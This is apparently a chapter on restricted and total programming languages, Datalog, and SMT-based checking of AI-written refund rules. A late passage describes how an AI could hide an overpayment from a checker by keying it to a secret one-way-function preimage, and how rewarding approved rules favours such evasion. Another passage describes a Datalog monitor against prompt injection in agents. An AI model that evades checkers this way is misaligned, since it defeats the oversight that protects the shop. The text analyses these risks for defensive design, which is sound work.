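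A list of n items might carry p₁·n + p₂·n(n − 1)/2 credits. The analysis treats p₁ and p₂ as unknowns, reads linear inequalities off the program, and uses a linear programming solver to find the smallest values that work. Here is how it can count the comparisons in insertion sort:

1. `insert` compares the new item with each item in the sorted list at most once, so that list needs one credit per item.
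2. Suppose the original list has n + 1 items and p₁ = 0, p₂ = 1. It then has (n + 1)n/2 credits.
3. Taking off one item leaves n items. Since (n + 1)n/2 = n(n − 1)/2 + n, the credits cover sorting those n items and leave one extra credit for each.
4. The extra credits stay with the items in the sorted list, where they pay for `insert`.

So insertion sort takes at most n(n − 1)/2 comparisons to sort n items, or 45 for ten items. *Potential Functions as Types* (2026) infers this bound. *Efficient Cost Bounds with Linear Maps* (2025) explains that the method uses n(n − 1)/2 instead of n² because the identity in step 3 keeps the inequalities linear.

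The bound depends on what the analysis counts. *Dependently-Typed AARA* (2026) counts each call to `insert` and each item that `sort` removes, which gives a bound of (n² + 3n)/2, or 65 for ten items. Its types do not record that sorting preserves a list's length, so later parts of the program cannot rely on this. *Handling Exceptions and Effects with Automatic Resource Analysis* (2026) extends the method beyond purely functional code.

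Like any sound method, AARA fails to find bounds for some polynomial-time programs. But it suits the shop better than a guarantee of polynomial time alone, because an AI can write the refund rule in a familiar style and the checker returns a formula for the bound. The shop can put its largest permitted order into the formula and reject the rule if the result is too high.

### Polynomial time and practical speed

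A guarantee that some polynomial limits the running time does not say how large the polynomial is. PolyC, a language that Chen, Fu and Long (2025), in *A Programming Language for Feasible Solutions*, designed to look like ordinary imperative code, computes exactly the polynomial-time functions. Its loops run once for each binary digit of an *iterable* variable, and no loop body may change such a variable. PolyC has no multiplication operator, because squaring a number inside a loop would double its length on every pass. It accepts this fragment, where z is iterable and x is not:

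```
z = x;
for (i < size(z))
    for (j < size(z))
        x = x + x;
```

Doubling x adds one binary digit, so the fragment lengthens x from n digits to n + n². A program may contain several copies of the fragment in a row. If x starts at 600, which has ten binary digits, it has 110 digits after one copy, 12,210 after two and about 149 million after three. After four copies it would have about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ digits and take about 2,800 terabytes to store. The shop would still need a limit on steps at run time.

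Chen and colleagues mention two cases in which polynomial time is a poor guide to practical speed. The Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm in theory multiplies large matrices in fewer steps than the usual methods, but its overheads are so great that nobody uses it. The simplex algorithm, which finds the best plan under linear constraints, takes exponential time on some constructed problems but is fast on most real ones. A language that guarantees polynomial time has to exclude the simplex algorithm in its usual form, even though AARA's solver could use it. It also has to exclude exact searches for the shortest delivery route, unless someone finds a polynomial-time method for them.

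The guarantee also doesn't make the $500 limit decidable, because the earlier rule that pays $501 only if M halts within n steps runs in polynomial time when n is the length of the order.

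## Datalog, a query language whose programs always finish

Datalog, a language for querying databases, reaches polynomial time by a simpler route than safe recursion or diamonds: its programs can combine the values they receive but cannot create new ones. It works on *facts*, such as `delegates(ana, ben)`, which records that Ana has delegated her authority to Ben. A *rule* has a conclusion on the left and conditions on the right. Suppose the shop lets managers approve large refunds and pass that power on:

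```
mayApprove(X) :- manager(X).
mayApprove(Y) :- mayApprove(X), delegates(X, Y).
```

Capital letters stand for any value. The first rule means that every manager may approve refunds, and the second means that anyone who may approve refunds can delegate that power. The second rule is recursive because `mayApprove` appears on both sides.

Two restrictions keep the results finite. Datalog has no function symbols, which would let a rule build a new value such as `deputy(ana)` from an existing one. Its rules must also be *safe*, meaning every variable in the conclusion appears in a condition. The rule `mayApprove(X) :- emergency(today)` is unsafe because it would let everyone approve refunds without defining which people that includes.

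### Evaluating the rules

Suppose the database contains these facts:

```
manager(ana).
delegates(ana, ben).     delegates(ben, cara).
delegates(cara, ana).    delegates(cara, dev).
delegates(eli, fay).
```

*Naive evaluation* applies every rule to all the known facts, adds the conclusions, and repeats until a round adds nothing. *Semi-naive evaluation* gets the same result with less work. After the first round, it considers only rule applications that use at least one fact added in the previous round, since any others would repeat earlier conclusions.

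| Round | New fact | Rule applications (naive) | Rule applications (semi-naive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `mayApprove(ana)` | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | `mayApprove(ben)` | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | `mayApprove(cara)` | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | `mayApprove(dev)` | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | none | 5 | 0 |

The delegations form a cycle from Ana to Ben to Cara and back to Ana. A Python function that followed them without recording which people it had already visited would loop forever. Datalog derives `mayApprove(ana)` again in round 4, but the fact is already stored, so nothing changes. Fay cannot approve refunds because Eli had no authority to delegate.

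### Why evaluation stops, and when it is fast

Six people appear in the data, so `mayApprove` can contain at most six facts. Every round except the last adds at least one, so evaluation takes at most seven rounds. In general, if the data and rules mention d different values, a relation with k arguments (its *arity*) can contain at most dᵏ facts. The work in each round is also limited, because a rule's v variables can take at most dᵛ combinations of values. If the rules stay fixed, so do k and v, and the total time is polynomial in the size of the data.

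Krötzsch's *Modern Datalog* gives the exact complexity of deciding whether a given fact follows from a program's rules and data. The problem is P-complete in *data complexity*, where the rules are fixed and only the data grows, so it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. It is EXPTIME-complete in *combined complexity*, where the rules can grow too, so it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time.

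Arity accounts for much of the difference. With 1,000 values, a relation of arity 2 can hold a million facts, one of arity 3 a billion, and one of arity 10 as many as 10³⁰. Even two values are enough to cause trouble. This program counts from 0 to 7 in binary, adding one fact per round:

```
count(0, 0, 0).
count(X, Y, 1) :- count(X, Y, 0).
count(X, 1, 0) :- count(X, 0, 1).
count(1, 0, 0) :- count(0, 1, 1).
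```

The same pattern with 60 columns needs only 61 lines, but it derives 2⁶⁰ facts. At a billion facts per second, that would take more than 36 years.

The polynomial guarantee therefore means less when an AI writes the rules, because the AI also chooses the arities. A checker can enforce a limit on arity by reading the program. If every derived relation has just one argument, as `mayApprove` does, the program belongs to *monadic Datalog*. The combined complexity of monadic Datalog is NP-complete, according to *Monadic Datalog over Finite Structures with Bounded Treewidth* (2008). Evaluating such a program can still be hard because a single rule can have many variables in its conditions.

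### What Datalog can express

Recursion lets Datalog follow a chain of delegations of any length. Relational calculus, the logic on which database languages such as SQL are based, cannot do this. *First Order, Fixpoint, and While*, a textbook chapter, proves a closely related limit by comparing one ring of 2n people, each linked to the next, with two separate rings of n people. A formula with r nested quantifiers ("for every", "there is") can refer to only r people at a time, and if the rings are large enough, no choice of r people reveals whether there is one ring or two. A Datalog program of two rules, one of them recursive, can distinguish the two cases by deriving who can reach whom.

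Plain Datalog is *monotone*, which means that adding facts to the database never removes a conclusion. Each condition requires some fact to be present, so a derivation remains valid when more facts arrive. The shop therefore can't use plain Datalog for a rule that lets people approve refunds unless they are suspended, because adding a suspension has to remove a permission. It needs negation:

```
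approver(X) :- mayApprove(X), not suspended(X).
```

Unrestricted negation can leave a program without a definite result. In Krötzsch's example, one rule labels a person underage if they are not an adult, and another labels them an adult if they are not underage. Applying both rules in rounds gives the person both labels, then neither, and so on forever. *Stratified negation* prevents this by arranging relations in layers and letting a rule negate only relations in lower layers, which have already been fully evaluated. A checker can enforce this by building a graph of which relations depend on which and rejecting any program with a cycle that passes through a negation. Evaluation still finishes, in time polynomial in the size of the data.

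How close does this come to expressing every polynomial-time query? Immerman, in *Relational Queries Computable in Polynomial Time*, and independently Moshe Vardi proved that relational calculus with an operator for recursion expresses exactly those queries, provided that the database includes an ordering of its values. The harder half of the proof describes a Turing machine's run in logic:

1. Suppose the machine takes fewer than nᵏ steps on a database with n values. Using the ordering, a row of k values can act as a k-digit number in base n, which is enough to number every step and every cell of the machine's tape.
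2. A relation records which symbol each cell contains at each step.
3. A cell's next symbol depends only on its present contents and those of its two neighbours, so a fixed formula can fill in each step from the one before. The ordering identifies the neighbours and the previous step.
4. The query's answer is whatever the machine has written in its final state.

Datalog with stratified negation can express the same construction. Charalambidis, Nomikos and Rondogiannis give a version for Datalog itself in *The Expressive Power of Higher-Order Datalog*, assuming the input has a certain form.

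The standard example of a query that needs the ordering is *parity*, which asks whether a set has an even number of members. With an ordering, Datalog can go through a non-empty set of refunds one by one, alternating between two labels:

```
odd(X)    :- first(X).
even(Y)   :- odd(X), next(X, Y).
odd(Y)    :- even(X), next(X, Y).
evenTotal :- even(X), last(X).
```

Without an order, the rules cannot single out a first refund. If the database contains only the set of refunds, any relation the rules derive can depend only on which of its arguments are equal. Beyond a certain size, adding one more refund doesn't change which of these patterns the rules derive, so the answer cannot alternate. This limit doesn't affect the shop because, as Immerman points out, real databases always store their values in some order. Many Datalog systems also have a built-in counting operation.

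### Comparing two approval policies

Suppose an AI rewrites the shop's approval policy, and the shop wants to be sure that the new policy never authorizes anyone the old one would not. This property is called *containment*. One program is contained in another if, on every possible database, all of its results are also results of the other. Two programs are equivalent if each contains the other. The shop can run both policies on today's staff list and compare the results, but Shmueli (1993) proved in *Equivalence of Datalog Queries Is Undecidable* that no algorithm can decide containment or equivalence for every pair of Datalog programs.

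The proof uses context-free grammars, which are sets of rewriting rules that generate strings. For example, the rules S → up down and S → up S down generate "up down", "up up down down" and so on. They correspond to this program:

```
peer(X, Z) :- up(X, Y), down(Y, Z).
peer(W, Z) :- up(W, X), peer(X, Y), down(Y, Z).
```

If `up(X, Y)` means that X reports to Y, and `down(Y, Z)` that Y manages Z, the program finds people equally far below a common boss. In slightly simplified form, the argument runs:

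1. Translate two grammars into programs this way. Each program links two points exactly when some path between them spells a string that its grammar generates.
2. If the second grammar generates every string that the first does, then every path that satisfies the first program also satisfies the second. The first program is therefore contained in the second.
3. If only the first grammar generates some string, write that string as a single chain of facts. The first program links the two ends of the chain and the second does not, so containment fails.
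4. An algorithm for containment would therefore determine whether one grammar generates every string that another does, and no algorithm can do that for all grammars.

As with two LOOP programs, a checker can find any difference between two Datalog programs, here by trying databases one after another, but it cannot always confirm that they agree. Shmueli, crediting Haim Gaifman, shows that no algorithm can always determine even whether deleting one condition from a rule changes the results.

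It is decidable whether a plain Datalog query can return anything on any database. If the rules mention no particular values, a derivation that works on one database still works after every value in it is replaced by the same one. The checker therefore only has to run the query once, on a database with a single value and every possible fact about it. This method fails once the language has negation. Consider the rule

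```
extra(X) :- newApprover(X), not oldApprover(X).
```

A query can compare two authorization policies by returning everyone the new policy authorizes but the old one does not. An algorithm that could decide whether this query returns anyone on some database would also decide containment, which is whether the old policy authorizes everyone the new one does on every database.

Containment is decidable for some restricted kinds of program, including those without recursion or negation. Barceló, Romero and Vardi report in *Does Query Evaluation Tractability Help Query Containment?* that it is also decidable if only the containing program is non-recursive, although checking it can take doubly exponential time. The shop could therefore check whether a recursive policy ever authorizes anyone other than managers and their direct delegates. Containment is also decidable for monadic Datalog, which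 covers the original two-rule delegation policy. *Query Containment for Highly Expressive Datalog Fragments* (2014) studies larger families of such programs.

### Soufflé and arithmetic

Plain Datalog cannot add up the prices on an order, because the total might be a number that appears nowhere in the data. Practical systems therefore add arithmetic. One of them is Soufflé, a fast Datalog engine whose documentation acknowledges that arithmetic makes the language Turing-complete. Soufflé's *Introduction to Datalog* gives this example of a program that never finishes:

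```
A(0).
A(i + 1) :- A(i).
```

Each round adds another number. Adding the condition `i < 9` would stop this program, but no algorithm can determine for every Soufflé program whether evaluation stops. Soufflé also lets records contain other records of the same type, so rules can build longer and longer lists.

*The Complexity of Datalog on Linear Orders* (Grohe and Schwandtner, 2009) considers Datalog programs that work on an infinite set of values, such as numbers. If the programs can only compare values, whether a query returns anything is decidable and EXPTIME-complete, just as it is for an ordered set of two values. If they can instead step from each value to the next, the question is undecidable.

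Most systems accept that some programs won't finish. Krötzsch describes one exception, EmptyHeaded, which let programmers set how many times a rule runs, much like fuel. A team could instead ban arithmetic and building records in recursive rules. Each remaining use of arithmetic then creates only finitely many values, and no rule can feed them back to create more. A checker can enforce the ban with the same dependency graph it uses for negation.

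The shop can still compute totals with *aggregates*, operations such as `sum` that run once on a completed relation. But Krötzsch's engine, Nemo, removes duplicates before adding, so a rule that sums only the refund amounts would count two $300 refunds as a total of $300. A customer could then exceed a $500 limit on total refunds unnoticed. To prevent this, the rule must include each refund's number alongside its amount.

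### Analysing programs and controlling agents

Datalog is useful for checking programs written in other languages. An early tool, CodeQuest, stored facts about Java source code and used recursive rules to find, for example, where one method overrides another. Its ideas led to the company Semmle, which GitHub bought in 2019. Another tool, Doop, traces how data moves through compiled Java programs. Soufflé's developers originally built their engine for this kind of analysis.

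Such an analysis can finish even if the program it examines runs forever, because it works from a finite set of facts about the program's text. One example in Soufflé's documentation finds which assignments may have given a variable its current value at each point in a program. It assumes that execution can take any path through the code, including paths that the program's conditions rule out, so it can report possibilities that never occur. Rice's theorem leads us to expect this of a sound checker.

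Datalog can also control what an AI agent does. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor called FORGE that records an agent's messages and tool calls and, for each one, which others may have influenced it. One policy marks an event as tainted if it comes from an untrusted source or depends on a tainted event, and tracks secret data in the same way. It blocks any email to an outsider that is both tainted and secret. Recursion lets the policy trace an influence through any number of steps.

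On AgentDojo, a test in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads, FORGE cut the success rate of attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%. It also blocked useful work, and the agents' success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. In simulated customer service, with policies on matters such as cancellations and refunds, the success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a shop. The median decision in these simulations took under a millisecond.

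Palumbo and colleagues chose Datalog partly because its evaluation always ends in a verdict. But FORGE runs on Soufflé and lets policies call outside functions, so evaluation is guaranteed to end only for policies that don't use those features to create new values recursively. FORGE can also use a language model to translate English rules into Datalog, but the translation may omit or misstate a condition. *Policy Description Language for Authorization using Logic-Based Programming* (2026) describes a language meant to make policies readable as written, with English-like statements that run as Datalog.

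### Datalog written by language models

*DatalogBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on 136 tasks. For each task, the model had to write a Soufflé program from an English question and the names and types of the relations. The researchers then ran the program on databases that the model had not seen. Claude Opus 5, given a sample input and output, had the best score for a single attempt, 75.7%. Coding agents, which had up to four turns to correct their programs after a run on a sample database, did better. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.1%, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 scored 86.8%.

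Of the single attempts, 27.2% failed to compile and 14.8% compiled but gave wrong results. In over half of the compile failures, the model had invented a helper relation without declaring it or giving it consistent types. A compile failure is safe for the shop because the program never runs. The agents eliminated nearly all of the compile failures but were less successful with programs that ran but gave wrong answers. Codex reduced these from about 29 per run of 136 tasks to 23, and Claude Code reduced them to 17.

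Most of the agents' remaining errors were in recursive programs. Both agents scored about 97% on tasks whose reference solutions used neither recursion nor helper relations. On tasks whose solutions used both, Codex scored 69% and Claude Code 75%. In each run, about 16 of each agent's programs gave the right output on the sample database but failed on other databases. Similarly, an approval policy that works on today's staff list could fail when someone adds a delegation.

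## When a decidable question is too expensive to answer

An algorithm can check that a recursive Datalog policy never authorizes anyone except managers and their direct delegates, but the check can take doubly exponential time. "Decidable" means only that some algorithm always answers eventually. For some decidable questions, logicians have proved that every algorithm takes impractically long on some inputs, so faster computers and better programmers can't remove the difficulty.

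### How the cost climbs

*Propositional satisfiability*, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments. SAT is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. If a standard conjecture holds, every algorithm for SAT takes exponential time on some formulas.

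Deciding whether a program with a fixed amount of memory can reach a bad state is PSPACE-complete, like the size-change test. The earlier rule with ten bits of memory had at most 1,024 states. Each extra bit doubles that number, so a rule that keeps a 64-bit total can have 2⁶⁴ states. Visiting them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

Beck compared LOOP programs using *Presburger arithmetic*, the theory of addition without multiplication. Its statements can also contain "for every" and "there is". Suppose the shop pays refunds in $5 and $7 vouchers. The statement "for every amount y above x, there are numbers a and b such that y = 5a + 7b" is true when x is at least 23, because $23 is the largest amount the vouchers can't make. In *Super-exponential Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic*, Fischer and Rabin (1974) proved that for some constant c above 0 and all large enough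 n, every algorithm for deciding these statements takes more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some statement of length n. If c were 0.1, a statement of 100 symbols could take more than 2^1,024 steps, and one of 110 symbols more than 2^2,048. The same bound applies to the length of the shortest proofs, so asking the AI for a proof would not avoid it.

Deciding a statement takes this much computation only when the number of switches between "for every" and "there is" grows with the statement's length. Haase remarks in *A Survival Guide to Presburger Arithmetic* that applications rarely need such statements. The problem is NP-complete for statements that use only "there is".

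Statements in the logic *WS1S* can add only fixed amounts to a number, but they can also refer to finite sets of numbers. If the numbers stand for positions in a customer's order, a set can mark the returned items. The usual method translates a statement into an automaton that reads the order item by item. *Nested Antichains for WS1S* (2015) explains that each switch between "for every" and "there is" can make the automaton exponentially larger. The running time can therefore grow to a tower of exponentials whose height increases with the statement's length. Albert Meyer proved in 1972 that no algorithm for deciding WS1S can keep its running time within a tower of fixed height.

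For WS1S, such results matter even for statements a few hundred symbols long. Stockmeyer and Meyer proved in *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem* that any circuit that correctly decides every WS1S statement of up to 610 symbols needs more than 10¹²⁵ gates, which is more than the number of protons that could be packed into the known universe.

Checking whether two programs in the simply typed lambda calculus evaluate to the same result can take similarly long. Evaluation always ends, so a checker can run both programs and compare the results, but Richard Statman proved in 1979 that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the time this problem takes, either. *Simply typed convertibility is TOWER-complete even for safe lambda-terms* (Nguyễn, 2023) describes an algorithm whose running time is bounded by a tower with a height set by how deeply the programs'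 function types are nested. Proof assistants handle a more general version of the problem whenever they check that two expressions are equal.

The difficulty of these problems can be measured by how deeply a LOOP program must nest its loops to decide them. Two levels are enough for SAT and Presburger arithmetic, while WS1S and Statman's problem need three. No LOOP program can decide the *reachability problem* for *vector addition systems*. Such a system has several counters and a list of actions, each adding or subtracting fixed amounts. For example, an action might turn one open claim into two vouchers. No action may take a counter below zero. The reachability problem is whether some sequence of actions leads from given starting values to given final values, such as zero claims and zero vouchers.

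Ernst Mayr proved in 1981 that reachability in vector addition systems is decidable, but its complexity remained unknown for another 40 years. Czerwiński and Orlikowski showed in *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete* (2021) that the complexity grows like the Ackermann function. They build systems with 6k counters that simulate a machine that can test whether a counter is zero, as long as that machine's counters stay below fₖ(n), where fₖ is the kth function in Meyer and Ritchie's sequence. Adding six counters therefore raises the bound from fₖ(n) to fₖ₊₁(n). Jérôme Leroux independently reached the same conclusion in *The Reachability Problem for Petri Nets is Not Primitive Recursive* (2021).

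### A refund rule with 100 conditions

Even a rule without loops can be expensive to check. Suppose an AI writes a refund rule with 100 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the parcel arrived late. Each condition sets two amounts:

```
a1 = 2 if c1 else 3
b1 = 3 if c1 else 2
```

The rule has a pair of lines like this for each condition from c1 to c100, and it pays the sum of all 200 amounts. With k conditions there are 2ᵏ paths through the rule, so a checker can't try them all when k = 100, just as it can't try every 100-bit input. A person can see at once that each condition adds exactly $5, so the rule always pays $500 and stays within the limit.

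Checkers usually pass such questions to an *SMT solver* ("satisfiability modulo theories"), which combines a SAT solver with procedures for arithmetic and other subjects. AWS's analysis of Cedar policies relies on one. The checker asks the solver for an order on which the rule pays more than 500, and if the solver proves that none exists, the rule is safe. Monniaux (2016), in *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, describes the usual method:

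1. The SAT solver treats each comparison in the formula as a yes-or-no variable and chooses values for some of the variables.
2. The arithmetic procedure tests whether numbers exist that fit those choices.
3. If none do, the procedure picks out a set of choices that contradict each other. The solver adds a *learned clause*, which forbids that set from then on.
4. The search ends when the solver finds a solution or when the learned clauses leave no choices.

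Suppose first that the rule ends by paying its total or 500, whichever is smaller. If the total is at most 500, the payment is the total. If the total is larger, the payment is 500. Both cases contradict "the payment is more than 500", and neither contradiction involves any of the 100 conditions, so two learned clauses eliminate all 2¹⁰⁰ paths.

Without the cap, the solver chooses values for all the conditions, and the arithmetic procedure finds that the amounts add up to only 500. This contradiction depends on all 200 amounts, because if the solver ignored one, that amount could be anything and the total could exceed 500. The learned clause therefore rules out only one path, and the solver must repeat this process for every other path.

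Henry, Asavoae and colleagues studied formulas with this structure in *How to Compute Worst-Case Execution Time by Optimization Modulo Theory* (2014). Every solver they tried took exponentially longer as the number of conditions grew. To speed up solving, they added facts that follow from the program. Here, the useful facts are a1 + b1 ≤ 5, a2 + b2 ≤ 5 and so on. The solver can prove each of these 100 inequalities by considering two cases, or 200 cases in all. Adding the inequalities then shows that the total is at most 500, whatever the conditions are. With such facts added, they analysed some control programs in under a minute that had previously timed out.

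A more compact formula is not necessarily easier to solve. *A Concurrency Problem with Exponential DPLL(T) Proofs* (Hadarean, Horn and King, 2015) compares two ways of describing the same problem about parallel programs. One was much smaller for large problems, but both needed exponentially many learned clauses.

### How often hard cases occur

The worst cases behind these results seem rare in practice. *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh, 2026) reports that SAT solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables, mostly from checking hardware and software. Even WS1S has a widely used solver, MONA.

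Part of the explanation is that one learned clause can eliminate an enormous number of choices, as it did for the capped rule, but nobody fully knows which formulas allow this. Having variables that form loosely connected clusters, one proposed reason that practical formulas are easy, is not sufficient. Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016) proved in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* that formulas with such clusters can still require exponentially long proofs. Singh and colleagues suggest instead that solvers work through a formula in pieces and carry only a short summary, such as the inequality a1 + b1 ≤ 5, from one piece to the next. They prove that certain formulas about computer arithmetic have short proofs for this reason, but also that no algorithm can always determine whether a family of formulas has short proofs.

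Small or familiar formulas can still be hard to solve. The solver's usual method takes exponential time to prove the *pigeonhole principle*, which implies, for example, that if 100 cashiers handle 101 refunds, some cashier handles at least two. *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (2017) notes that formulas people design for solver competitions are often very hard despite being much smaller than industrial ones. Difficult cases sometimes force developers of methods based on WS1S to find workarounds, restrict their inputs or abandon the logic, according to *Lazy Automata Techniques for WS1S* (2017).

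So far, solvers have mostly succeeded on formulas whose writers had no reason to make them hard to solve. An AI trained or instructed to get rules past a checker might have such a reason. It could use a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but apparently very hard to reverse. The AI would pick a secret order code, apply the function to it, and write a rule that pays $600 whenever an order's code gives the same result. To find the overpayment, the solver would have to reverse the function. Buss (2018), in *(Un)Reasonable (In)Effectiveness*, lists reversing such functions among the problems that researchers expect to be hard for any practical search method.

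If the shop rejects every rule that the solver cannot settle before the timeout, an AI gains nothing by writing rules that are hard to check, although it can waste the shop's computing time. If the shop instead approves a rule after an hour without a counterexample, the checker is no longer sound, and any training that rewards approved rules would favour rules whose overpayments are hard to find.

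### Where SMT solving becomes undecidable

SMT solvers also accept formulas from undecidable logics, and for some of these formulas no time limit would be long enough. Whether a logic is decidable depends on which operations it lets formulas combine with quantifiers such as "for every". These operations include applying an *undefined function*, which the solver may interpret in any way that fits the formula.

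| Formulas | Decidable? |
|---|---|
| Whole numbers with addition, and undefined functions, without quantifiers | yes |
| Whole numbers with addition, with quantifiers (Presburger arithmetic) | yes |
| Numbers of a fixed size, such as 64 bits, with or without quantifiers | yes |
| Whole numbers with addition and multiplication, even without quantifiers | no |
| Whole numbers with addition, undefined functions and quantifiers | no |

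The last row is undecidable because a quantifier and an undefined function can together reintroduce multiplication. If f(0) = 0 and f(x + 1) = f(x) + 2x + 1 for every x ≥ 0, then f(x) = x². Since 2ab = (a + b)² − a² − b², a formula can use f to express multiplication, so Matiyasevich's theorem applies.

Limiting numbers to a fixed size makes the question decidable, because "for every number" then covers a finite list. Answering it can still take a very large amount of computation. *On the Complexity of the Quantified Bit-Vector Arithmetic with Binary Encoding* (2016) reports that the problem with quantifiers and uninterpreted functions is complete for nondeterministic doubly exponential time.

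Tools that verify programs need quantifiers for statements such as "every refund so far is at most 500". A solver uses this statement by applying it to particular refunds, and there are infinitely many it could try. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) explains that solvers choose by looking for expressions that match a pattern. If the formula mentions refund 17, for example, the solver applies the statement to refund 17. This often works, but a solver can miss the one case the proof needs, or generate irrelevant cases until time runs out. *Towards Bit-Width-Independent Proofs in SMT Solvers* (Niemetz, Preiner and colleagues, 2019) nevertheless reports solving many formulas in a logic that combines quantifiers, undefined functions and multiplication.

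### What a time limit costs

Shah and colleagues tested solvers on 4,086 queries from Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. The queries came from projects already verified with the solver Z3, so nearly every failure means that a solver could not verify correct code.

| Solver | Solved within 10 seconds | Solved within 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| cvc5 | 90.5% | 95.3% |
| Sundance | 86.7% | 90.2% |
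| Z3, when it must also produce proofs | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| Alt-Ergo | 77.4% | 82.8% |

With proofs switched on, Z3 took between ten seconds and a minute to solve about 600 of the queries. A checker with a ten-second limit would have rejected them all.

Whether a solver finishes in time can also depend on details that don't affect a formula's meaning. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, shuffled the order of the statements within SMT queries and gave the solvers 20 minutes for each version. On randomly chosen queries from a tool that searches programs for errors, Z3 finished about 95% of the versions. On queries from the same tool that at least one solver had previously failed to solve, Z3 finished only 43%. In some cases, a solver took nearly 16 minutes on the original query but almost no time on a reordered version.

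A sound checker has to reject every rule it cannot settle in time. For the shop, a safe rule that times out is as useless as one the language cannot express, so slow checking reduces what an AI can write in practice. An AI can read in the language's manual that loops are banned, but it is harder to predict which rules will time out, because that depends on the solver, its version, the computer and even the order of the lines.

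A timeout also does not show the author which part of the proof failed. *Synthesizing Proofs Using Proof Sharding and Exploration* (2026) recommends splitting the program and proving the parts separately, much as the shop's solver could consider one condition at a time. Sometimes a small rewrite is enough. Adding a cap of 500 to the rule with 100 conditions changes none of its payments but lets the solver approve the rule after two cases.

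## Configuration, policy and sandbox languages in use

Most of the languages that companies use for configuration and policies avoid questions that take a lot of computation to answer by leaving out the features that raise them. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, recommended this approach in *The Rule of Least Power* (2006). In it, Tim Berners-Lee and Noah Mendelsohn advise authors to choose the least powerful language that suits their purpose, because other people's software can then do more with what they publish. For example, other software can average or plot a weather site's table of temperatures, but it can do little with a program that draws a weather map except run it.

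The rule doesn't specify how much power is "suitable" or which power to give up, and loops are only one candidate. matklad (2024) argues in *Primitive Recursive Functions For A Working Programmer* that people who praise a language for not being Turing-complete usually want other properties that have little to do with Turing-completeness. The five languages below all restrict loops, but much of their practical value comes from their other restrictions.

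| Language | What it removes | What it guarantees | What tools can check | What users cannot write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhall | recursion, open-ended loops, text comparison | every program reaches a final value | types, and claims about particular values | a rule that depends on the wording of a message |
| Starlark | recursion, `while`, classes, exceptions | repeatable results | little beyond basic mistakes | a search that runs until it succeeds |
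| Cedar | all loops, stored state | a decision on every request | which requests a policy allows | a rule that adds up the prices on an order |
| eBPF | loops that its checker cannot follow | safe use of memory, and an end to every run | memory use and halting | some long loops and complicated branches |
| Clarity | recursion, lists without a maximum length | a known maximum cost for each call | that cost | one call that pays everyone in a growing table |

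### Dhall

Dhall is a language for configuration files. Its author released it in 2016 to answer common objections to programmable configuration, according to Haskell for All (2016). It has typed functions but no recursion, so a loop has to use a built-in function such as `Natural/fold`, which applies another function a given number of times. Dhall is based on F-omega, a strongly normalizing extension of System F, so every well-typed program reduces to a single *normal form*, an expression that cannot be simplified further.

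A reviewer can read a Dhall program's normal form, which is its fully evaluated result, instead of the program itself. If an AI writes 300 lines of Dhall to set refund limits for a shop's 20 branches, the normal form is a plain list of 20 limits. Dhall can also compute a fingerprint of the normal form, which stays the same when someone renames variables, adds comments or reorganizes the code. If the shop asks an AI to tidy the file, the shop can compare the fingerprints from before and after to confirm that the limits haven't changed.

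For functions this comparison works in only one direction. Two functions with the same normal form are equivalent, but equivalent functions can have different normal forms. Winitzki (2025), in *Programming in System Fω using Dhall*, gives the example of a function that computes (1 ∸ x) ∸ 1. The answer is 0 for every x, but Dhall cannot simplify the expression to 0 until it knows x. Assertions have the same limit. The shop can write

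```
let test = assert : refund 600 ≡ 500
```

and Dhall will reject the whole file if the two sides differ. But an assertion that the limit holds for every amount will usually fail even when it is true, because Dhall has to reduce both sides to the same expression while the amount is still unknown.

A normal form can also be enormous:

```
let double = λ(t : Text) → t ++ t
in  Natural/fold 50 Text double "x"
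```

A Dhall program that doubles a one-character text 50 times produces 2⁵⁰ characters, more than a petabyte. The announcement of Dhall acknowledged that a file could take longer than the age of the universe to evaluate, but considered this unlikely to happen by accident. Winitzki agrees, and adds that a malicious author could do it on purpose. The announcement also suggests that a program's type limits how complex its normal form can be. The type does limit the form's structure, but not its size, since the type of this program is just `Text`.

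Dhall cannot test whether two texts are equal or measure a text's length. The ban is meant to stop people from writing configuration that works by picking text apart. Termination doesn't require it, because comparing two texts always ends. For example, a shop's refund rule cannot check whether the reason is the text "damaged", so the shop has to define a type with the alternatives Damaged, Late and Lost, and the rule must cover all three. This is an improvement when the shop knows the possible reasons in advance, but it doesn't help with a customer's free-form message. In the forum post *Config languages (and Dhall)*, one user complains that the bans on text comparison and recursion seriously limit the language. The user also dislikes having to spell out types in basic functional code, and finds that a mistake in a large file can produce an error message pointing to the far end of the file.

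### Starlark

Starlark looks much more familiar to most programmers, because it is a dialect of Python. It was originally the extension language of Bazel, a tool that builds software from source code. Bazel's *Starlark Language* lists what it leaves out, including recursion, `while`, classes and exceptions. A `for` loop has to go through a finite collection, and the program may not change the collection in the meantime. This loop never ends in Python, because each pass adds another item to the list:

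```
for item in order:
    order.append(item)
```

Starlark stops it with an error.

These rules do not guarantee that every program halts. According to the documentation of Starlark in Go, a widely used implementation, a program can loop forever without recursion by applying a recursive built-in operator to a list that contains itself. Structural recursion ends only on finite data, and such a list has no innermost part. Turner's total languages don't have this problem because their programs cannot build such a list. Applications that use the Go version can also switch on recursion and `while`, so the shop cannot tell from the name "Starlark" which loops are possible.

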